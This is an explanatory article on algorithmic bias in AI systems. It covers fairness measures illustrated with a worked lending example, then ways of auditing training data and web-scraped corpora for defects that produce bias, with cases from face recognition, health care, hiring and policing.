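# Algorithmic bias and fairness gerrymandering: finding and repairing unfairness in AI systems trained on flawed data

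## What makes a model biased, and the numbers used to show it

Algorithmic bias is an objectionable disparity between social groups in the output of a computer system. A lending model is biased if it refuses reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another. A translation program is biased if it always translates doctors as men and nurses as women. Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, to mean the difference between an estimate's average and the true value, so a model can be statistically unbiased and still be biased in the sense used here.

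Educational testers argued over how to measure fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the current debate to 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used in US courts was unfair to Black defendants. Researchers have since proposed dozens of fairness measures. They have also found that a model can pass a measure for women and for Black people but fail it for Black women, a problem they call fairness gerrymandering.

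### How a model learns a rule

Developers build a machine learning model by collecting past cases and having a program find a rule that fits them, rather than writing the rule themselves. For a lender, each past case is a borrower. The features are the facts on file about that borrower, such as income, time in the current job and earlier late payments. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, here whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula until the scores it computes from the features are as close as possible to the labels. The lender then applies the formula to new applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown.

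The textbook chapter *Classification* defines the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who have the outcome Y. With unlimited data, a lender could calculate this score by finding everyone whose file matched the applicant's and working out what share of them repaid. Real data never include enough people with every combination of features, so the algorithm has to generalise from people who are only similar.

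To turn the score into a decision, the lender sets a threshold and approves everyone above it. If a mistaken approval costs as much as a mistaken refusal, the best threshold is one half, but bad loans usually cost more than good ones earn. *Classification* uses the illustration of a bad loan that costs six times what a good one earns. Approving an applicant then pays only if r is greater than 6(1 − r), so the threshold is 6/7, or about 86%.

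### How disparities arise without intent

None of these steps requires a prejudiced developer. The same textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes a 2016 investigation into where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood had the service was less than half the share of White residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas based on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. That may well be true, but the disparity still arose because American cities are segregated and cost varies by area.

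Bias often starts with the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Police records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime, so a model with arrests as its label learns partly where the police have been looking. Lum and Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on data from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people for drug crimes at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups use drugs at roughly equal rates and race was not an explicit input. Similarly, a hiring model with managers' performance reviews as its label learns any prejudice the managers had.

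A model also learns less about small groups because it has fewer examples of them, and an overall error rate can hide the resulting mistakes. If a group makes up 5% of the test cases, the model can be wrong about half of that group and add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Even with accurate labels and plenty of examples, a learning algorithm has no general way to distinguish knowledge from stereotype. "Smokers get cancer" and "girls like pink" are both patterns in the data, and the algorithm will learn either one if it improves its predictions.

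Automation can improve on human decisions. *Introduction* cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than the human judgement it was compared with.

Deleting race or sex from the data usually fails to remove bias because the remaining data contains proxies. A proxy is a permitted piece of information, such as a zip code, that carries information about a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which law or policy restricts unfavourable treatment. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still treat applicants differently by race if it receives their zip codes.

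Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a university course text, uses the term "folk theory" for the belief that removing a sensitive attribute, such as sex, makes a model fair. A visit to Pinterest was once slightly more likely to come from a woman than from a man. One visit is almost no evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history of such weak proxies can identify it fairly accurately. Developers can't simply remove every proxy, because some are also relevant to the prediction. The age at which someone began programming, for example, correlates with sex in many societies, but it also helps to predict who will be good at a programming job.

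### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A harm of allocation occurs when a system gives a group less of something people want or need, such as loans, jobs, school places, or medical care. A harm of representation occurs when a system's output stereotypes, demeans, or leaves out a group, whether or not anyone loses a loan or a job as a result.

Machine translation is a well-known example of the second kind of harm. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates from Turkish into English has to pick one. *Introduction* reports that when sentences about occupations were translated into Turkish and back, every translation engine tested returned the stereotyped pronoun. The choice could be predicted almost perfectly from the share of women in the occupation and the habit in written English of using "he" when the sex is unknown. In another case, the computer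 scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for Black-sounding names were much more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records than searches for White-sounding names. This may be because users clicked more often on advertisements that matched a stereotype, and the advertising system was built to maximise clicks.

The two harms can affect the same person, for instance if an employer looks up an applicant's name and sees such an advertisement. But they need different measurements. A loan decision is a yes or a no, and in principle one can check it against what the borrower did afterwards, while a sentence about a nurse has no such outcome to check. The measures below are for allocation.

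### One lender, five measures

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a loan. If approved, 300 of the applicants from A and 200 from B would repay. The lender's model approves 300 people in A, of whom 240 repay, and 200 people in B, of whom 160 repay.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
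| Group A | 240 | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 40 | 260 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome. Here, that is the share that would repay, which is 60% in A and 40% in B. Unlike the measures that follow, the base rate describes the applicants rather than what the model does with them.

| Measure | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | approved people who repay, by all approved | 240/300 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
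| True positive rate | approved people who repay, by all who would repay | 240/300 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved people who default, by all who would default | 60/200 = 30% | 40/300 = 13.3% |
| Selection rate | approved people, by all applicants | 300/500 = 60% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Impact ratio | a group's selection rate, by the highest group's | 1.00 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

The lender can defend this model with the first two rows. Approved borrowers default equally often in both groups, so by that test B's applicants were not held to a higher standard, and a person who would repay has a four-in-five chance of approval in either group. A critic can attack the model with the other three rows. Group B gets two loans for every three that go to A, which violates demographic parity, the requirement of equal selection rates. The model also fails equalized odds, which requires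 equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, because people who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to A. (Whether that favours A is debatable, since a loan that ends in default can harm the borrower.) Both sides' figures are correct. When base rates differ, no model that makes errors can have both equal precision and equalized odds.

The impact ratio adds no information to the selection rates, but it can be compared with a well-known threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, has long published a "four-fifths rule" for hiring. Under the text in EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's model, at 0.67, is below that threshold. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically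 and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are too small to be reliable. With 500 applicants in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the lender's gap of 20 percentage points. The rule is only an analogy for lending, and the commission has now approved its withdrawal even for hiring, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), but 0.8 remains a useful benchmark.

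Here "positive" means that a person repays, but credit analysts often call default the positive outcome, as *Classification* points out. Under that definition, the false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model refuses, which is 20% in both groups. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it catches, which is 70% in A and 86.7% in B. The same decisions now have equal false positive rates and unequal true positive rates, so readers of a fairness report should first check which outcome counts as positive.

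Calibration applies to scores, not to yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if, in every group considered, people with a given score have the outcome at about that rate. For example, about 70% of people with a score of 70% should have it. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a. The lender's equal precision in both groups does not establish calibration. Among the people it refused, 30% in A would have repaid but only 13.3% in B, so a refusal implies a different chance of repayment in each group.

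Calibration is often the easiest property to obtain. *Classification* describes a standard model that predicts income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, with no special effort. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that anyone has worked on fairness. It also describes a whole set of people with the same score, so it does not give any one person's true chance of repaying.

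A real lender would have trouble filling in the first table because it sees whether approved borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have. It can calculate selection rates, the impact ratio and precision from its own records, but true and false positive rates require an estimate of how refused applicants would have behaved. The lender also needs to define "repaid". In a Federal Reserve dataset with scores and outcomes for 174,047 people, a bad outcome includes being 90 days or more late on at least one account, which is very different from the lender losing its money.

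Disagreements like the lender's occur in practice. *Classification* uses the Federal Reserve data to calculate what would happen if a lender set its thresholds to maximise profit, again assuming a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. The true positive rate for Asian applicants would be twice the rate for Black applicants. If the lender equalised selection rates instead, the false positive rate for Black applicants would be more than three times the rate for Asian applicants.

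The 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a court risk score, involved two measures of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black and White defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which satisfied one measure. ProPublica looked at errors instead and found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants.

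None of these figures shows why a gap exists. A selection rate of 40% in group B could come from a prejudiced loan officer whose past decisions shaped the data, from lower wages in B, or from a model with too little information about B's members. Each cause would need a different remedy, even though the counts would look the same.

### Groups and individuals

Group fairness is any requirement that a statistic of the decisions, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate, be equal across a list of groups. Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly if they are similar in the ways relevant to the decision.

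The difference matters because a lender can satisfy a group measure while treating individuals badly. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, the lender could approve 40 of the 300 people it had refused in B, chosen by lot. B's selection rate would rise to 48%, and 48/60 is 0.8. On average only about five of the 40 would repay, so precision in B would drop from 80% to about 69%, and the other 260 people would stay refused only because they lost the draw. The lender could instead cancel 50 approvals in A. That would leave 250 approvals in A against 200 in B, which also gives 0.8 but helps nobody in B. Anyone who repairs a model or inspects a repair therefore has to check how it changed decisions for individuals, as well as the group statistic.

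Individual fairness is harder to measure because somebody has to decide who counts as similar. Suppose two applicants have the same income and payment history, but one lives in a rich zip code and the other in a poor one. A lender who thinks zip code is irrelevant would consider them similar, while a lender who has found that zip code predicts default would not.

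## Checking the training data for defects that become bias

Many causes of a gap in approvals or errors are in the data before anyone trains a model. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), from the Justice Department and other US agencies, lists three data problems that can lead to discrimination: unrepresentative data, historical bias, and other errors. An inspector has to find out which defect is present, because more data fixes only some defects. The four below are common in records and photographs. Text and images scraped from the web have further problems.

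### Too few examples of a group

If 950 of 1,000 training faces have light skin, an adjustment that improves accuracy on light-skinned faces and reduces it on dark-skinned faces will usually lower the total error, so the learning algorithm keeps it. With only 50 dark-skinned faces to learn from, the model can also learn to rely on incidental details of those photographs.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports the best-known test for this defect, carried out in 2017 on three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold the programs. The existing test collections were unbalanced. In IJB-A, a US government collection, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South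 Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale.

| Share of faces misclassified | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Picture quality was a possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it misclassified. The companies did not disclose their training data, so a shortage of dark-skinned women in it is an inference. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research that fits this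 inference, in which Western face recognition systems did better on Western faces and Asian systems on Asian faces.

Those products are long out of date, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a person. The most detailed recent figures on recognition are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In some searches the database included the volunteer's picture, and failing to return it counted as a missed match. In the others, any face that scored above the threshold counted as a false match.

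| | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a false match, threshold 0.7 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| Searches that missed the right person, threshold 0.9 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 17.0% | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for anyone, but it missed Black men most often. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a correct match rate of over 99% at the setting police use, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's results. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million custody images. The person at risk from a false match is someone in the database, who becomes a possible suspect, not the person in the search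 photograph. Police rules require two people to check each match by eye and to look for other evidence.

*FRTE Demographics*, a page on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's continuing face recognition tests, traces the two kinds of error to different defects. False match rates can differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent, and having too few faces from a group in the training data can cause this. Missed matches depend much more on the photograph, such as whether the lighting was too weak for dark skin. Training on more faces from that group may therefore reduce false matches, while missed matches may call for better cameras and lighting.

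The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tests it on the same photographs. Within one range of thresholds, the new algorithm found every volunteer and made no false match in any group. At a much stricter threshold, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. The new algorithm is a large improvement on the old software, which dates from 2020 according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But the test photographs were mostly of good quality, while police often search with stills from security cameras and doorbells.

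Laboratory progress has been slow to reach police work. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use a biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says police inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was not evidence. The problem extends beyond Britain. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people match, then compares this false match rate across regions of birth, age groups and sexes. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,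 persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the differences persisted in the latest results.

An inspector should be careful with the phrase "not statistically significant", which can mean that groups fare equally or that the test was too small to tell. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* uses it to describe differences between groups in a live police system at two of three thresholds. When the laboratory tested the older search software at a threshold of 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women gave a false match and none for White people did. The laboratory, which had 60 Black women among its volunteers, considered the variation too small to assess as significant.

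An inspector can look for this defect by counting the training examples in each group and each combination of groups, then comparing error rates on a test set with enough people in each. More data usually helps if it comes from the group that has too few examples.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

A model can have plenty of examples from every group and still be biased because its label isn't the outcome people care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. It predicted each patient's health care costs, which insurers already record and which are generally higher for sicker people. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients have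 less access to care.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. One receives $9,000 of treatment in a year, and the other receives $7,000 because she can't easily get to a clinic. Ranking patients by predicted cost would place her as less in need of help, even if the predictions were perfect.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients whom the algorithm had given the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

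That increase comes from a simulation, though people often quote it as the effect of correcting the label. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. They also trained new models on different labels, which is the more realistic repair. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that bias in the study fell by 84% after a move away from predicting cost alone. Here "bias" means the extra illness among Black patients with a given score, so the 84% does not conflict with the smaller change in who was selected.

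More cost records would have made the algorithm better at predicting cost without removing the bias. An accuracy test that also uses cost as the label cannot reveal the bias, since a model can predict costs equally well for both groups. The inspector needs an outcome the developers did not train on, such as blood pressure or the number of chronic illnesses. If groups with the same score differ on that outcome, the label is suspect.

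### Labels that record past decisions

Sometimes the label is a decision made by the people whose judgement the model is supposed to improve on. The usual example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team there had started building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was not rating men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it ignore those terms, but it could still have sorted candidates by sex in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

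Anonymous sources gave Reuters this account, and Amazon did not publish the label or any error rates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the problem came from past hiring decisions and how much from the small number of women among the applicants.

Hiring decisions alone could bias a model. Suppose managers hired 30 of every 100 qualified men and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. A model trained to predict who was hired will give a qualified man a 30% chance and a qualified woman a 15% chance. Both scores are perfectly calibrated to the hiring record. Ten times as many records would make the 15% estimate more precise but would not close the gap.

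The inspector looks for groups that did equally well on something the decision-makers did not judge, but received different decisions. If women and men got the same marks on a work test, graded without names, and managers still hired fewer of the women, then the label reflects the managers' preferences. The inspector can also compare people who were hired. If the women consistently outperform the men hired alongside them, they probably had to meet a higher standard. But the inspector has to find out who measured the performance, because a manager's review may repeat the prejudice in the hiring decision.

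The remedy is to train on a different label, such as the test mark itself. Deleting suspicious words, as Amazon did, keeps the same label and leaves other proxies for sex in the data.

### Outcomes recorded only for some people

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can distort a comparison of groups in either direction.

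In the earlier example, the lender's records show a repayment rate of 80% in both groups, although the true rates among all applicants were 60% in A and 40% in B. Another million loans under the same policy would show 80% again.

The lender could measure what it is missing by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it lent to 30 of the 300 people it refused in B, about 4 would repay and 26 would default. A bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, so the test would cost about as much as 152 good loans earn. In a court or a hospital, random decisions could be unacceptable however little they cost. A cheaper method is to compare strict and lenient loan officers who see similar applicants, because the lenient officers approve some of the people the strict ones refuse.

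In predictive policing, the selection also affects the next round of data. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of drug crime, and every patrol records one offence wherever it goes. By chance, the existing records contain 55 offences in North and 45 in South. Each month the police assign 100 patrols. They could split them in proportion to the recorded offences, or send them all to the district with the most.

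| Month | Offences on record under a proportional split (North, South) | North's share | Offences on record if all patrols go to the top district (North, South) | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55, 45 | 55% | 55, 45 | 55% |
| 1 | 110, 90 | 55% | 155, 45 | 78% |
| 2 | 165, 135 | 55% | 255, 45 | 85% |
| 3 | 220, 180 | 55% | 355, 45 | 89% |
| 4 | 275, 225 | 55% | 455, 45 | 91% |

Under the proportional split, the initial accident persists even after the records have grown fivefold. If all patrols go to the top district, the accident soon looks like overwhelming evidence. The last two columns would be the same even if South had three times as much crime as North, because no patrol would be in South to record it.

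Lum and Isaac simulated this loop in their test of policing software in Oakland. They added 20% more recorded crime in the areas the software had picked, to represent what extra patrols would find, and this raised the software's crime predictions for those areas. In 2017, Ensign and colleagues proved mathematically that such a system can keep sending police to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. They also showed that giving less weight to offences police discover in heavily patrolled places can prevent this.

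The number of offences per patrol reveals the problem when both districts have some patrols. In four months of the proportional split, 220 patrols in North recorded 220 offences and 180 in South recorded 180, so both districts had the same rate of one offence per patrol. If one district has no patrols, its rate can't be calculated, and only random patrols or another source, such as reports from victims, can supply the missing information. Those reports have gaps too, because some people are less willing to call the police.

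The results of face recognition also depend on whom the police search for. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its test searches to match the mix of people police arrest, Black women's share of the wrong top candidates fell from 37% to 9%, and Black men's rose from 12% to 16%. Both calculations used the same software and the same threshold of 0.7.

### Splitting a group's excess error into bias, variance and noise

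Once the label is sound, an inspector can ask why a model makes more errors for one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the error into three parts. One of them is called "bias", in a narrow statistical sense unrelated to prejudice.

The definitions start from the best possible prediction for people with a given file, which is whichever outcome is more common among them. Noise is how often the real outcome differs from that best prediction. The other two parts depend on what would happen if developers trained the model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. Bias is the error that arises if the majority vote of those models differs from the best prediction. Variance is how often a single model departs from the majority vote. For two groups, 0 and 1, the gap in error is

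Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V are the average noise, bias and variance in each group.

Suppose one type of credit file is common in group A, and 70% of the group's members who have it repay their loans. Every model predicts that these people will repay, so the error for them is 30%, all of it noise. A different type is common in group B, and the error there could be higher for any of three reasons.

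| What happens in group B | Error in B | Excess over A | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance: 70% repay, but there are few examples, and 2 models in 10 predict default | 38% | 8 points | More examples from B |
| Bias: 70% repay, but the model is too simple to fit both groups and always predicts default | 70% | 40 points | A more flexible model |
| Noise: only 55% repay, so the file reveals less about who will | 45% | 15 points | New information about people in B |

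The 38% is less than the sum of 30% noise and 20% variance because a prediction that differs from the best one is sometimes right by luck. The formula accounts for this by multiplying the noise by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 30% + 20% = 38%.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on census data for 32,561 people, with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model wrongly predicted a low income for 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between the sexes shrank by 40%, so variance had caused a good part of it. Equalising the errors with only 1,000 people could have sacrificed accuracy to close a gap that more data would have narrowed anyway.

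An inspector can predict how much collecting more data would help by training the model on increasingly large portions of the existing data and plotting the error for each group. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. For the census model, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain. They then looked for the subgroups where the gap was largest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men in other occupations. One possible reason is that "manager" covers very different jobs, in which case a more detailed job category might help.

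Counting the examples from each group does not always show which groups a model will be least accurate for. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% depending on the ethnic group.

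Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error in both without new information or some added bias or variance. A developer who insists on equal error with the same data therefore has to make some predictions worse than they could be. This is a strong reason to look for better measurements first, although they may be expensive or intrude on people's privacy.

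Variance is the easiest of the three parts to measure. Retraining on random samples of the data gives a good estimate of it, but bias and noise both depend on the best possible prediction, which is usually unknown. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same point and adds that experimenters often cannot estimate bias or noise directly. They can still compare two models on the same data, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out. If a more flexible model narrows the gap and variance has not changed, the simpler model had a bias problem.

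### The order of the checks

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis. Their method relies on the recorded labels being correct, as do most error rates and learning curves, so the checks on the labels have to come first.

1. Write down the outcome that matters and compare it with the label. If the label is a stand-in, test it against another outcome among people with the same score. If it fails, choose a new label before doing anything else, since all later figures will change.
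2. Find out who produced the label. If it records a human decision, look for a measurement that those people did not control.
3. List the people who have no label because someone refused them or never searched them. For police or inspection data, divide the records by the number of searches. If part of the population has no outcomes at all, limit any claim about fairness to the people the data cover, or pay for a random sample of the rest.
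4. Count the examples in each group and combination of groups, in the test data as well as the training data. For photographs, compare lighting and sharpness too. A group that is too small in the test data needs more test cases before anyone reports an error rate for it.
5. Plot each group's error as the training data grow. If the gap is still closing, collect more examples from the worse-off group. If it has levelled off, try a more flexible model, and if that does not help, look for new information about the people for whom the errors are most unequal.

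The first three checks need little computing and, apart from the comparison of scores, can begin before anyone has trained a model. They require access to the people who know how the organisation made its records, and an outside inspector may have to negotiate that access.

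## Checking scraped text and images for stereotypes and missing groups

Language and image models learn from collections too large for anyone to check by hand. C4, a widely used collection of English web text, holds 365 million documents, and LAION-400M holds about 400 million captioned pictures. The files rarely record who wrote a page or who appears in a photograph, so inspectors cannot count the examples in each group. They have to use software to estimate who is represented, and also look at what the developers removed.

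### From the web to a training set

Most of these collections start with Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. Some countries have far more pages in it than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers hosting a sample of C4 pages and found that 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 34 and Nigeria fewer than one, although each country has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a page comes from, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American server.

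Developers then filter the pages. C4's filters dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, along with pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained any word on a list of "bad" words, or that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be in English. About a ninth of the text survived. The software behind *FineWeb2* (2025), a newer collection in many languages, has similar rules and drops pages with fewer than 50 words or more than one symbol for every ten words. Although none of these rules refers to a group of people, they favour long, edited prose over chat, and a language detector may not recognise a dialect.

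Removing duplicates changes how much weight each page or picture gets. A stereotyped stock photograph that a thousand websites use counts once instead of a thousand times. The effect can be large. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found duplicates in nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, a collection of about two billion pictures.

Scraped images are usually captioned with their alt text, the description a website attaches for people who cannot see the image. LAION kept an image only if CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored the image and its alt text as a close enough match. This filter may therefore remove images of people whom CLIP recognises poorly. Some developers replace the alt text with captions written by another model, so their dataset reflects how that model describes images.

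### What the C4 word list removed

The list of bad words used to filter C4 came from a search engine, whose developers had used it to keep those words out of automatic suggestions. The list removed about 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters. Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents by dialect, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from.

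| Dialect assigned by the classifier | Documents the word list removed | Share of the final collection |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnic group. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents containing "lesbian" or "gay". Most were sexual or offensive, as the list's makers intended, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Only 31% of all removed documents fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

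The figures for dialect are less reliable than they look. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to read texts from C4 that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. More than half of the texts had no recognisable features of it, and the share rose to 77% among those the classifier was surest about. Many were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% figure therefore covers pages the classifier labelled as African American English, whether or not they were written in it. The direction of the effect is better supported. When Deas and colleagues counted grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running", the word list had made every one of them rarer.

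### What recent audits of text find

Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 open text collections. In the general-purpose ones, it made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Nobody knows what the right share would be, since many speakers write in standard English online, but these figures are very low for a dialect with millions of speakers.

Collecting more pages would not necessarily help, because much of the dialect text in the collections is imitation. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others were posts by companies using the dialect to sell something. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure is unreliable.

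Some filters are word lists, but many developers now use models that score a page for quality or toxicity. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these models and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so a preference for formal prose cannot fully explain the difference.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters, including a list of sexual words used for C4, on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It also flagged 99% of those mentioning Central Americans, while a trained classifier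 flagged 0.4% of the same sentences. These percentages show which filters flagged a group's sentences, but not how often a group's sentences are removed overall, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

Two annotators in the same audit would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. This is not a general error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model, of the kind that screens a chatbot's messages, marked as toxic or demeaning.

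An inspector also needs to know how the surviving text describes each group. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose using software to find mentions of a protected attribute, then a classifier to judge whether the language about it is favourable. Dodge and colleagues had tried a simpler version on C4, counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned an ethnic group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model trained on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arab people. The gap in positive words was 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera's, so the choice of websites affects how favourably the text describes each group.

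Outsiders cannot run these checks on the training text of most commercial models because the developers do not release it.

### Offensive captions and skewed pictures

To see what happens as a collection grows, Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The share it rated as probably hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, or about five more captions in every 10,000. That is a relative increase of 15%, or 12% on the researchers' more cautious calculation. LAION-2B-en is about five times larger than LAION-400M, and it contained around 8 million such captions.

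Size may not have been the cause. LAION's makers had also lowered the minimum CLIP score for an image-caption pair from 0.30 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues suggest as one explanation. They found a clearer fault in the safety filter, which checked only the image, so some captions describing sexual violence against women passed because their images were harmless.

The labels that models gave to faces also got worse. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that some models trained on the two collections failed to match photographs of faces with the description "A photo of a human being". Racist and dehumanising labels became more common as the collection grew, particularly for Black men. Larger collections do not have to have this effect. *DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing better training pictures, reports models that classified at most 0.1% of faces in any group as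 non-human, although they still misclassified 20.7% of Black men as women in one test.

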